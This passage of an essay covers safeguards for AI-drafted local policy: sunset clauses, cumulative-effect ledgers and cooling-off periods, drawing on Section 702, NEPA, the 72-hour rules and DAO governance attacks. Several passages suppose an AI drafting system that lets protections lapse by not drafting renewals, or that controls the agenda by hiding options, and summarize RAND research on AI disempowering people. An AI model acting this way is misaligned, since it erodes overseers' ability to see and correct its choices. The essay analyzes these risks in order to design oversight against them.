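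Some lawmakers feared that telephone and internet companies would stop cooperating once the statute lapsed. But in 2008 the same court ruled that similar language in an earlier surveillance law kept existing orders binding after that law expired. Companies that refuse risk fines of $250,000 a day, Michigan Public reported. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, agreed that the lapse did not pose a horrific risk, but thought it irresponsible to take any risk that a vote could have removed.

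These nine months of continued collection gave opponents bargaining power, because Congress could refuse a bad renewal without losing the program overnight. Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought changes to the law for years, said in November that he had never felt so close to real reform, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). But the delay also removed much of the pressure to decide. By mid-July, Roll Call found that talks in the House had stalled and members were busy with other bills.

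The expiry of Section 702 didn't stop politicians from tying its renewal to other bills either. Five days after the lapse, Trump announced that he wouldn't approve a renewal without the SAVE America Act, an elections bill that includes voter ID rules. After Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, supporters of Section 702 looked for a way to renew it before the new Congress met. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued for acting at once because any renewal in early 2027 would be "very different." Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), which is openly hostile to the plan. On November 12, the campaign group Demand Progress and 26 others asked congressional leaders not to do this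 (*Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). The statute was still expired on November 20.

Refusal will be much more disruptive in March, when the court's approval runs out. The agencies will then generally need an individual order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR, in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, that they have been collecting the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. No court could handle that many applications. The executive branch may also try to fill the gap without Congress. In early June, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to replace the authority that would lapse. Reviewers who let a power expire need some assurance that officials won't restore it by other means.

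### When protections expire

The same lapse removed a protection for Americans. Congress had put Section 702 in Title VII of the law, and the sunset clause repealed the whole title. That included Section 704, which required intelligence agencies to get a court order before targeting an American abroad. Before 2008, they had needed only the attorney general's approval. Almost nobody in the debate wanted to weaken the court-order requirement, but it expired along with the disputed power in Section 702.

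A proposer can also use expiry to remove protections that it couldn't persuade anyone to repeal. On April 9, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, that directed the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and several other bodies to add expiry dates to their existing energy regulations, as far as the law allowed. An existing rule would lapse one year after its sunset clause took effect unless the agency extended it, and the agency had to let the public comment on the rule's costs and benefits before then. It could extend a rule repeatedly, for up to five years each time, and new rules would last no more than five years. The order exempted permitting systems authorized by statute, but it covered rules under laws including the Atomic Energy Act and the Endangered Species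 Act, some of which protect people and wildlife.

There is a reasonable case for making agencies review old rules. They rarely have time to, and a rule that made sense in 1975 may now cost money and bring no benefit. An agency that finds a rule useful can keep it.

An agency that wants to repeal a safety rule ordinarily has to publish its plan, answer objections and give reasons that a court can examine. Under the order, it would do this once, for the regulation that adds the expiry dates. Each rule would then end without the agency having to act again or argue separately for ending it. Critics doubted that this was lawful, since an agency is supposed to explain why it is dropping a particular rule. The approach also resembles bundling, because one decision covers many rules that have little in common.

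Under a sunset clause, the people a rule protects would have to persuade the agency to keep it. The agency's leaders mostly answer to the president who ordered the expiry dates, and outsiders can only comment. Even if the agency were not hostile to its rules, a small staff facing hundreds of expiry dates in the same year would run out of time to save some of them.

An AI system that drafts policy could do the same thing less noticeably. Suppose the transit plan lets the police use passengers' location records, but requires them to delete the records after 30 days. If the deletion rule expires after two years and the police's access doesn't, the system can end the protection just by not drafting a renewal. A protection should never expire before the power it limits, and reviewers should be able to put renewals on the agenda themselves.

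Deciding what counts as a protection will sometimes be hard. Kingsland's cooling requirement protects the water supply, but a company that wants to build a data center would see it as a burden that the council should have to justify again. A default based on who acts may be easier to apply than one based on who benefits. Under this default, policies that let a government or its software do something to people would expire, while limits on the government and its software would last until someone openly repealed them.

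### When nobody can afford expiry

A sunset clause gives reviewers leverage only if they could accept letting the policy expire. For example, a benefits office that handed its claims to software three years ago may have no caseworkers left. If the policy authorizing the software expires, nobody can decide claims, so the council will renew it on almost any terms. The clause then leaves the council worse off than having no clause, because the proposer knows the council must renew and can use the deadline to ask for more.

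The federal flood insurance program is an example of this. Buyers with federally backed mortgages must have flood insurance for houses in high-risk areas, and most get it through the program, so a lapse can hold up home sales across the country. Congress has agreed for years that the program needs reform because it has run up billions of dollars in debt. Instead of reforming it, Congress has passed more than 30 short extensions since 2017. The program lapsed for six weeks during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025, and Congress then extended it again.

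The council should be able to tell in advance whether it could let a policy expire at the deadline. It can ask what would happen on the first day without the policy, who would do the work, and whether anyone has tried it. If payments would stop, the council needs to make the policy practical to reverse again before it relies on a sunset clause.

Texas deals with part of the problem by giving an expiring agency a year to close, much as the surveillance law let existing court orders stay in effect. A wind-down period makes refusal less frightening, but it works only if the office uses the time to prepare, for instance by hiring caseworkers. Congress had turned to other bills within about a month of Section 702's lapse.

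The clause could also name a fallback that is better than nothing. In the dispatch example, where the reviewer wants a system of size 4, the proposer could get 10 at renewal if expiry left the city at −3. If the clause instead shrinks the system to 3 on the expiry date, the reviewer will accept nothing larger than 5. The benefits office's clause could return all claims above $1,000 to caseworkers and leave the rest with the software, so the office would need only enough staff for the larger claims. A proposer has no reason to draft such a clause, so the council would have to require it in every policy that expires.

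## Reviewing cumulative effects

A sunset clause brings policies up for renewal one at a time, so ten policies can each qualify for renewal even if they do serious harm together. Cumulative-effect review is meant to find that combined harm.

Suppose the police in the city with the night buses ask for the city's databases one at a time, starting with passengers' location records, then room bookings at the community center, then parking payments. Each database brings a benefit of 2 because it helps solve some crimes. Each also harms privacy by 1 on its own, plus 1 for every database the police can combine it with. For instance, the bus records may show that a passenger rides to the same street every Tuesday evening, and the room bookings may show that a support group for alcoholics meets there then.

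With *n* databases there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the total harm is *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2, or *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

| Databases | Benefit | Harm, counting each alone | Actual harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 | −5 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 55 | −35 |

A council that reviews each request as if it were the only one sees a benefit of 2 and a harm of 1 every time, and approves all ten. It believes the city has gained 10, when the city has lost 35. A fully informed council would refuse the third database, because it adds a harm of 3 for a benefit of 2. But a request for parking payments will naturally describe only those payments, and most of the harm depends on what data the police already have.

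Comparing the total with the starting point isn't enough either. The city is as well off with three databases as with none, so if the council checked only for a net loss, it would keep the third, even though the city would gain 1 by dropping it. A proposer could use the gains from good early steps to offset the loss from a bad later one, which is bundling spread over time. The council should therefore also ask what the city would gain by removing each step.

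### Running the review

The council first sets a baseline date before the earliest change it wants to examine, and that date has to stay fixed. Suppose the benefits office raises its limit on claims settled by software by 5 percent each quarter, and needs a full council vote once the limit is more than 25 percent above the baseline. If the baseline stays at $1,000, the fifth rise would bring the limit to $1,276, so the director has to go to the council after 15 months. If each approval resets the baseline, every rise is only 5 percent above it, and the limit can keep rising for ten years, through forty reviews, without a full vote.

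This can happen without anyone intending it. A new director will tend to compare the limit with what it was on their first day. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the same habit among researchers who treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, and so underestimated how far the stocks had already declined.

The council can fairly adjust the baseline for outside changes such as inflation, but not for its own earlier approvals. If prices rise 3 percent a year for a decade, a limit of $1,344 is worth what $1,000 was at the start. If the council knowingly accepts the whole accumulated change in a full vote, it can reasonably start a new count from there. It should still keep the original figure beside the new one, since a series of full votes can lead to drift just as the quarterly ones did.

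The next item is a ledger of every change since the baseline date. For each change, it records the text, the proposer's forecast of its effects, and what it would take to undo it. The ledger has to include changes that were never voted on, such as the connections that made other offices dependent on the benefits software.

The choice of measures matters because a simple count can understate the harm. The number of databases open to the police would rise from one to ten, but the number of pairs of databases would rise from zero to 45, and most of the harm comes from the pairs. A better measure might be how much of a volunteer's week an analyst can reconstruct from everything the police can search. Several measures are safer than one combined score, because a proposer could improve a combined score by adding something cheap and popular to the proposal.

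The threshold for a full vote should apply to the cumulative effect, whatever the size of the latest step. Nobody will know in advance exactly how harm grows as changes accumulate, so it makes sense to set the threshold low and accept some false alarms, though not so many that members stop paying attention. A proposer that knows the threshold can stop just short of it, so the council should hold a review every few years even if the threshold hasn't been reached.

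The council also has to decide in advance which steps to undo if a review fails. If everything stays in force until members agree on what to remove, a council split 4-4 keeps all ten databases. A stronger default stops new steps immediately and suspends those approved since the last successful review, unless a majority votes to keep them.

### Measuring who decides

The most important cumulative change may be in who makes decisions, which is harder to measure than the number of databases. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organization RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure it. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal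 if it would stop being decisive after losing any member. A five-member board that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, one for each possible group of three members.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions (roughly, how widely the power to settle matters is spread), the size of the minimal coalitions, and how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems. They identify three ways people lose collective control, and the board of five shows why one metric wouldn't be enough to track them.

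One route is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people hold decision-making roles. If the city cuts the board to three people and leaves routine cases to software, a minimal coalition needs only two members instead of three. Another is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. If the city keeps five seats but gives two to AI systems, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one is entirely human, and three include just one person. When the two AI systems agree, they need only one person's vote to win, so the people can outvote them only if all three vote together.

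The last route is AI agenda control. People hold all five seats again, but an AI system chooses the options they see. If it never offers the option of keeping the caseworkers, no three members can get that result, even if they all agree on it. An auditor who looked only at the seats would find nothing wrong. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this route the most subtle because people wouldn't know about the options they had lost.

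The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A town where one mayor decided everything would also fit this description, so the metric of composition is needed to tell whether people or AI systems are in control. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not regain control from AI systems. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be complicated and expensive. Moon and Boudreaux want governments to monitor how far they are from this end state. But this distance could be misleading, because people might well lose those skills while several coalitions still formally existed.

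They make four recommendations. Researchers should develop tests of how AI systems affect human decision-making, since current evaluations cover capabilities, safety and alignment. RAND is working on such tests, called "agency audits." For high-stakes matters such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure, policymakers should consider setting a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. Governments and other organizations should track the composition of these coalitions over the years, because in gradual disempowerment no single change looks catastrophic. These organizations should also check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, much as the benefits office would in a rollback drill.

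A real government would need data that few now collect. In Kingsland, for example, people cast every vote on the data center ordinance, so only the chat sessions show that an AI system had any part in it. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the system's authority covers. To review agenda control, a city would also have to record the options the system considered and dropped.

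Even good records would be hard to interpret. A falling override rate could mean that the system has improved or that people have stopped checking it. Occasionally planting an obviously bad proposal, as Anthropic did with its testers, would help tell the two apart. Reviewers would also find it hard to tell whether a coalition is decisive, because that depends on what would happen in votes that never took place. If five board members always agree with the AI system, nobody can tell whether three of them could defeat it.

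*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) offers a partial way around this. It treats a whole AI system as a rule that turns people's preferences into an outcome, and converts yes-or-no properties from social choice theory into matters of degree. One such property, non-imposition, requires that every option can win under some set of preferences. Unlike with a city council, an auditor could run a drafting system thousands of times with different instructions and list the options that never appear.

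### Environmental review in the United States

American agencies have decades of experience with cumulative review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires a federal agency to publish a statement of environmental effects before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) reports that rules from the White House Council on Environmental Quality required agencies to consider certain cumulative effects from 1978 to 2020 and again from 2022 through 2024. An agency had to look at its project together with other past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects.

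Courts also stopped agencies from "segmentation," or splitting a project so that each part looked harmless. One test is whether a part has "independent utility," meaning it would be worth building by itself. In 2014 a federal appeals court applied this principle to a gas pipeline through Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The company had upgraded the line in four connected projects, and the regulator had reviewed one of them without properly considering the other three. The court ordered the regulator to reconsider its review, but the new sections had been carrying gas since November 2013.

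The same court found a larger omission in August 2023. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway that a group of Utah counties wanted for carrying crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. No one disputed that the railway was meant to expand oil production. The court found that the Board had not properly analyzed the effects of the extra drilling or of refining the oil on the Gulf Coast, near communities "already overburdened by pollution," and it canceled the approval.

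These reviews were slow. The White House council found in 2020 that environmental impact statements took about four and a half years on average. Congress set page limits and a two-year deadline in 2023, but the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which favors narrower review, complained that the deadline had little effect because of exceptions. Lawyers for the mining industry, writing for Bloomberg Law, blamed NEPA and litigation for a 17-year delay at the Kensington gold mine in Alaska. The mine's best-known lawsuit, which reached the Supreme Court in 2009, was about the Clean Water Act, so the example is weaker evidence against NEPA than it sounds.

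Kranz and Perls cite research finding that long delays under NEPA are rare and usually result from understaffed agencies and overlapping standards. None of this evidence separates the burden of cumulative review from that of the rest of the review. In the railway case, the Board finished its statement in August 2021, 15 months after the counties applied, and the legal dispute over the approval continued until May 2025. Fear of such lawsuits leads agencies to write longer statements. An AI system could produce ten thousand pages of analysis with almost no effort, so the work would fall to whoever had to read them.

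On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 8-0 for the railway in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that an agency need not study the effects of projects that are separate in time or place from the one it is reviewing, and that courts should largely defer to the agency on where to draw that line. The Court reasoned that other authorities would review the wells and refineries. Kranz and Perls respond that more and more projects may be exempt from review, and that most federal environmental laws deal with one source and one pollutant at a time. Each agency could then leave the combined effects for another to assess, and nobody would assess them.

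Three justices reached the same result on narrower grounds. A railway has to carry whatever lawful freight customers bring, so the Board couldn't have rejected this railway because of its oil freight, and the justices saw no reason to make the Board study harms it had no power to prevent. This is sensible, and it suggests giving cumulative review to a body with authority over the total. The Board had no such authority over oil wells, but a city council has it over its own departments.

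It is uncertain how much cumulative review survives the ruling. Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, consider the ruling the end of the modern era of environmental law, at least for NEPA. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) is more cautious, saying that the focus on the "project at hand" may be a departure from cumulative review but that this is "not a given."

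The administration had already begun removing the requirement by another route. The council's rules rested on a 1977 order by President Carter, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. The council concluded that it might have no authority to bind other agencies without that order, and withdrew all its NEPA rules that April. It also advised agencies to avoid the concept of cumulative effects in their own procedures. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the public sent about 108,000 comments, roughly 90,000 of them form letters, and the council finalized the withdrawal without changes in January 2026. The next month the Interior Department dropped its own requirement to analyze cumulative effects, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*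 reported.

Interior had meanwhile adopted an exemption for energy projects covered by Trump's declaration of an energy emergency, allowing 28 days for an impact statement instead of the usual two years. In June 2025, it used the exemption to approve the expansion of a Montana coal mine, although all the coal was for export to Japan and South Korea. It issued the final statement and the approval together. In the statement, the department cited the Supreme Court's ruling and maintained that it didn't have to analyze the effects of burning the coal.

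Congress never voted to end cumulative review. The rules depended on one president's order, so another president could remove them. A city that wants the safeguard to last should put it in its charter, where neither the proposer nor the next mayor can remove it without others' agreement.

NEPA also lacks the last part of the procedure. It requires an agency to consider harm but not to avoid it, so an agency can find that a project will do serious cumulative damage and approve it anyway. Courts can send a bad analysis back to the agency, but NEPA doesn't require another vote when an accurate analysis finds serious harm.

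### Who keeps the ledger

An AI system that drafts most of a city's policies will often be the best available analyst of how they interact, but it also has the greatest conflict of interest, because it would be reviewing its own work. The same conflict arises in environmental law, where the council's 2025 guidance encouraged agencies to rely on documents that a project's own sponsors prepared.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, doubts that audits and public registers can work for long, because they depend on the same human expertise that is disappearing. In Sahoo's simulation, such measures delay the point of no return from 15–20 years out to 25–35 years out, but don't prevent it. Those numbers depend on the assumptions of a speculative model and deserve little weight. The underlying worry is still reasonable, because audits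 only protect people if someone is able to carry them out.

However, a city clerk can keep much of the ledger without special expertise, by recording what the council approved, when, and what the proposer predicted. If the proposer forecast that the software would wrongly refuse two claims in a thousand, and a hand-checked sample later shows nine in a thousand, the clerk can tell without understanding the software that the forecast was wrong. After a few years, this record would help the council judge how far to trust the proposer's predictions.

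Finding the interactions is much harder. Two hundred approved changes make 19,900 pairs, more than any city's staff could examine, and some harms will involve three or more changes. The council will probably need AI systems to search for them, preferably including one that did not help draft the policies. City employees and residents should also be able to add entries, because a caseworker may notice a problem that no system was set up to find.

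Reported harms are usually easier to check than to find. Someone who claims that bus records and room bookings together reveal who belongs to a support group can demonstrate it in ten minutes. A finding of no cumulative harm can't be checked that way, because the analyst may have missed a harm or left it out. The council can therefore readily use a proposer's warnings, but should treat a proposer's finding of no harm as weak evidence.

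### Undoing harm that no single step caused

Once the council finds that ten databases together do a harm of 55, it may want to know which one caused it. The first database did a harm of 1 when the council approved it, and the tenth added 10, but only because the other nine were already there. If the council had approved the ten in the opposite order, the first database would have added 10 and the tenth would have added 1.

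The council can reduce the harm without deciding which database is to blame. Removing any one of the ten reduces the harm by 10 and the benefit by 2. The next removal reduces the harm by 9, and so on. If the council continues until two databases remain, the city is ahead by 1 instead of behind by 35. If some databases are more useful than others, the council can remove the least useful first. A rule that always removed the newest would be simpler, but a proposer could protect the measure it cared about most by getting it approved early.

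Approvals are harder to revoke when people have relied on them. If twenty data centers each have a valid permit and together they drain the aquifer, every owner can fairly object that their own permit did no harm. The council could prevent much of this by stating in each permit from the start that all allowances will shrink if total water use passes a set limit.

The Clean Water Act contains a version of this idea. For a polluted river, states calculate how much of a pollutant the water can take and divide that amount among the sources, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that any one factory ruined the river. The method works best on factories and sewage plants, which need permits. Farm runoff mostly doesn't need them, which is one reason many American rivers remain polluted. A limit on the total would fail in a similar way if some departments could add steps without entering them in the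 ledger.

Removing a step may also not undo all of its harm. If the council ends police access to the parking payment data, the police will still have whatever they have already copied. The original approval should therefore have required them to delete their copies whenever access ends.

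## Cooling-off periods before a policy takes effect

Reviewers need time to use any of the other safeguards. A council member has to find section 14 of the transit plan before asking for a separate vote on it, and a clerk has to enter a new database in the ledger before anyone can see what it adds to the other nine databases. A cooling-off period requires the proposer to allow that time. There are three kinds of existing waiting periods, and each protects people against something different.

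Reading time is the period between publication of the final text and the vote. It helps mainly against bundling, because it gives reviewers a chance to find a rider, but they still need a way to vote on the rider separately.

A delay before effect is the time between the vote and the day the policy starts. During the delay, reviewers can change their minds while the old arrangements are still in place and nobody has spent much on the new ones. This helps prevent a fait accompli, unless the proposer acted before the vote. In Kingsland, the city manager learned of the missing hearing in April. With a 60-day delay after the March 9 vote, the data center ordinance would have started on May 8, so the council could have dropped it before it took effect. But the delay might also have postponed the discovery. The conservation group that raised the problem may have looked only because of the rezoning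 request, and the businessman might not have filed that request until the ordinance was in effect.

An objection window gives people outside the reviewing body a fixed time to challenge a decision before anyone acts on it. It also helps stop proposers from carrying out a decision before anyone can complain, especially when they would gain by doing so.

None of these waits does much to guard against incremental steps. The benefits office could complete a 60-day wait every quarter, and a 5 percent rise would still look small at the end of it. A wait can still limit the speed of change. If the office has to finish one 60-day wait before starting another, it can make at most six changes a year, however quickly its AI system drafts them.

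| Where | Kind of wait | Minimum length | How officials can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House bills | Reading time | 72 hours | Simple majority vote |
| California bills | Reading time | 72 hours | Governor's emergency statement and a two-thirds vote |
| Major US regulations | Delay before effect | 60 days | The agency finds "good cause" |
| EU public contracts | Objection window | 10 or 15 days | Listed exemptions, such as having no rival bidders |
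| Blockchain organizations | Delay before effect | Varies | Emergency procedures, in some organizations |

### Seventy-two hours to read a bill

The US House requires the text of a bill to be public for 72 hours before members consider it. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Legislative Measures in the House of Representatives (The "72-Hour Rule")* (2025) explains that this requirement replaced a three-day rule, under which a bill released on Monday evening could reach the floor on Wednesday morning.

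A simple majority can waive the 72-hour wait by adopting a special rule for the bill. Members normally have to wait a day before voting on the special rule, but the House can shorten that wait because its "legislative day" ends whenever it adjourns. On June 23, 2016, it adjourned at 1:34 a.m., met again at 2:30 and took up a special rule for a spending bill three minutes later.

A special rule can also rewrite a bill after its introduction without restarting the 72 hours. House leaders have promised to wait until the third calendar day after publishing a major change of this kind, but the House's rules don't require this. Members had eight hours to read the 2025 budget bill and would have had to read 130 pages an hour to finish it. More time might not have helped much, since Representative Flood missed a clause that had been public for three weeks.

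The House's official precedents describe an older three-day waiting period for compromise bills agreed with the Senate as "often waived" (GPO, *Deschler-Brown Precedents, Volume 16, Chapters 32*).

California's version is much harder to waive. Voters added it to the state constitution in 2016 by approving Proposition 54. According to the text in Capitol Weekly's *A Deep Dive into Prop 54*, a bill must be online "in its final form" for 72 hours before the vote, so a late amendment restarts the 72 hours. A chamber can skip the wait only if the governor declares a state of emergency and explains in writing why the bill can't wait, and two-thirds of the chamber then agrees in a separate recorded vote.

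In practice, the wait applied only to the last vote before a bill went to the governor, so the chamber where a bill started could still pass it without waiting, according to CapRadio's *Experts Say Prop 54 Offered Transparency But Should Apply To More Votes* (2017). Observers told CapRadio that the measure had made the legislature more accountable in its first year, but this was their impression and was not based on a count of votes changed by the extra days.

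KQED's *Proposition 54 Would Bring New Transparency Rules to the Legislature* reported opponents' argument that lobbyists would use the three days to kill bills they disliked. The opponents had a point, because three days are most useful to people who are already watching the legislature, many of whom are paid to do so. However, lobbyists may also find a clause that everyone else has missed.

### Sixty days before a regulation starts

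Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a major federal rule, such as one with an economic effect of $100 million a year, generally can't take effect for 60 days. The wait begins once both houses of Congress have received the rule and it has appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Some of the law's sponsors wanted Congress to have a chance to reject a rule before companies spent money complying with it.

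Agencies often cut the wait short. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined all 462 major rules from President Biden's term. Its report *Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that 119 of them, about a quarter, had effective dates that were too early, although the agencies had claimed no exception. Nineteen fell short by less than five days, but 43 allowed less than half the required time, and some took effect before Congress had received them. Agencies claimed an exception for another 82 rules. GAO had earlier found that almost 30 percent of rules from President Trump's first term broke the requirement.

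Much of the cause is clerical. Both houses require paper copies, and the House also requires an ink signature and delivery to particular rooms. Agencies have to print an effective date before they know when Congress will log the rule as received. Seven of the nine Energy Department rules that allowed 60 to 62 days from publication fell short, while all eight that allowed at least 75 days complied. The Department of Health and Human Services, responsible for 53 of the 119 early rules, sometimes knowingly began the waiting period before official publication because its long Medicare rules took weeks to publish and had to meet deadlines set by law.

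Congress has overturned 42 rules under the act, but the wait didn't necessarily change those outcomes. Copeland (2018), in *Errors and Inconsistencies in GAO's Reports on the Congressional Review Act*, pointed out that Congress can use the same procedure after a rule has taken effect. For example, a member could still have introduced a resolution in late March 2018 against a rule that took effect the previous November. The wait therefore has little effect on whether Congress can end a rule, but it affects whether people have already paid to comply by then.

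Copeland, who had worked at GAO for 24 years, also criticized how the agency counted violations. For instance, GAO had treated a rule as received by Congress once either house had it. The 2026 report uses the date when the second house received the rule, so its figures are more reliable on that point.

### Ten days to object to a contract

The European Union's waiting period is meant to keep public contracts from being signed before losing bidders can challenge the award. Public authorities there used to sign as soon as they had chosen a winner, sometimes to keep a disputed choice from being reversed. A losing bidder with a good complaint could then get damages but not the contract. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Modifications Introduced by Directive 2007/66/EC* (2017) calls this a "race to signature."

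Under a 2007 directive, an authority must tell losing bidders why they lost and then wait at least 10 days before signing the contract, or 15 if it doesn't notify them electronically or by fax. If a bidder files a challenge, the authority can't sign until an independent review body has ruled on it, or at least on whether to keep the contract on hold. If the authority signs anyway, a review body can in some cases cancel the contract.

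Bidders use these rights. Courts and review boards issued about 50,000 first-instance decisions on public contracts from 2009 to 2012, and bidders most often asked them to set aside an authority's decision. That figure covers all kinds of challenges, and the Commission had no EU-wide system for tracking them, so it doesn't measure how many results the wait changed. Earlier practice offers better evidence, because the Commission found that before the wait became mandatory, ordinary courts had not acted quickly enough to stop a signing.

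The 10 days work because the losing bidders have a reason to examine the decision, know the business and can stop the signing by filing a complaint. A policy rarely has opponents in that position. The transit plan affects each passenger only a little, so few would spend a week studying it. A city could make up for some of this by notifying groups likely to object, such as a privacy organization or the drivers' union, and letting them suspend the policy until someone independent has heard the objection. But if anyone could do this for free, opponents could suspend every policy. In the EU, bringing or defending a challenge typically costs 0.4 to 0.6 percent of the contract's value, which discourages frivolous challenges but would also keep out a small neighborhood group.

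### Time locks and Tornado Cash

Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) use software to enforce cooling-off periods. A DAO is a group that manages money or an online service through a blockchain, a shared public record that no single member controls. Members vote with digital tokens, which they can usually buy. A proposal includes a plain-language description and the code that carries it out. In many DAOs, the code runs automatically if the proposal passes. A time lock holds the approved code for a set period so that members can inspect it before it runs.

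*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a time lock alone doesn't stop a harmful proposal. Someone has to notice the harm, and someone has to have the power to cancel the proposal before the delay ends. A longer delay isn't always safer, because it also slows urgent repairs.

In May 2023, members of Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace, approved a proposal that looked harmless. Its author then replaced the contents before they took effect, and the new version took the organization's assets. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process*, put the loss at about $2 million. The waiting period didn't reveal the danger, because members who inspected the proposal before the switch were checking contents that would never take effect. A much longer wait wouldn't have fixed that, but members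 could have treated the author's ability to change the contents as a warning sign.

The text that takes effect has to be exactly the text that reviewers approved. A city clerk can check this with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the document. Changing even a comma changes the code. The clerk would record the fingerprint when the reading time starts and compare it at the vote and again on the effective date. Any correction would go back to the reviewers and restart the wait. This would annoy people who only want to fix a typo, but if the proposer could decide which changes are minor, a significant change could take effect without review.

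An ordinary policy can also change after approval through the things it refers to. If the benefits policy lets "the department's current software" decide claims, the supplier can change who gets benefits by installing an update, without any change to the policy's text. The policy should name a specific version of the software and include any manual it relies on. Security fixes can't always wait 60 days, so the council could allow updates that don't change decisions. The office would test this by running last year's claims through both versions.

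Reviewers also need an accurate description, since few will read the full text. Ma and colleagues used software to compare 25,051 DAO proposals with their code and found that about 90 percent lacked a complete and consistent description. Most of the proposals with no description of the code came from one platform, but about 80 percent of those on other platforms also had missing, incomplete or inconsistent descriptions. When the software was tested, a little under a fifth of the omissions it flagged were false alarms, so the true figure is probably somewhat below 90 percent. For AI-drafted policy, someone other than the proposer should write the summary or at least check it against the text.

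### What goes wrong during a wait

The simplest failure is that nobody looks at the proposal. In October 2023, an attacker proposed taking control of the assets of Synthetify, another DAO. Voting stayed open for seven days, no member voted against it, and the DAO lost $230,000. Ma and colleagues blame a lack of instructions on how to take part. Participation is often low even where members do vote. Madhwal and colleagues found that, in the median DAO, only about 3 percent of the people registered to vote on members' behalf took part in a typical recent proposal.

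The number of people checking a proposal can matter more than the number of days they have. Suppose a careful reader has a 10 percent chance of finding a hidden flaw each day. One reader would have a 27 percent chance of finding it within three days and a 65 percent chance within ten. Five readers working separately would have a 79 percent chance of finding it within three days, though real readers tend to miss the same things, so the gain would be smaller. A longer wait doesn't help if nobody is reading. The council should therefore name the people who will check a proposal and have them report what they checked. At least one of them should be able to stop the proposal.

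In November 2023, an attacker bought tokens in Indexed Finance, a DAO that had lost most of its active members, and proposed to take its remaining funds. One of the founders drew members' attention to the proposal and urged them to vote no, and they narrowly defeated it. Six days later, a second attacker tried with enough tokens to win the vote. According to *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), members could stop this attack only by passing their own proposal, which would have locked the funds away forever. The attacker settled for about $10,000. Members had time to respond to both attacks, but in the second they did not have enough votes to defeat the proposal.

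A fixed wait also fails if proposals arrive faster than people can check them. Suppose a council's lawyer can properly check 20 pages an hour. A 400-page code takes 20 hours, which fits into a three-day wait if the lawyer does little else. Five such codes published on the same morning take 100 hours, more than the 72 hours in the wait. An AI system could easily produce five, and the Transportation Department's general counsel has already spoken of "flooding the zone." The wait should therefore grow with the length of the text, and the waits for proposals that need the same checker should run one after another.

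A cooling-off period also fails when the proposer uses the wait to make refusal more harmful. In the dispatch example, the proposer can get everything it wants once the old system has fallen to −2. If the system loses one point a month through neglect, a two-month wait before the vote is enough. The school district's board likewise had three months to consider the pupil formula, and the wait made refusal harder.

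The EU's rule prevents this because the authority can't sign the contract during the wait. A similar rule for policy would bar the proposer from closing the old system, hiring for the new one or signing contracts that depend on approval. The city would also have to keep maintaining the old system. Some preparation is reasonable, but the proposer's own budget should cover its cost if the council rejects the policy.

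### Limiting emergency exemptions

Some policies are too urgent for a cooling-off period. If a city's water is contaminated on Tuesday, the council shouldn't have to publish an order to shut the pumps and then wait until Friday to vote on it. But an exemption for emergencies gives the proposer a reason to call any policy an emergency.

Beanstalk, a DAO that ran a digital currency, shows how much damage an exemption from a cooling-off period can do. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for the length of a single transaction and used it to gain two-thirds of the votes. An emergency procedure let a majority that large put a proposal into effect immediately. The two-thirds requirement gave no protection because the attacker could get the votes with borrowed money. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million.

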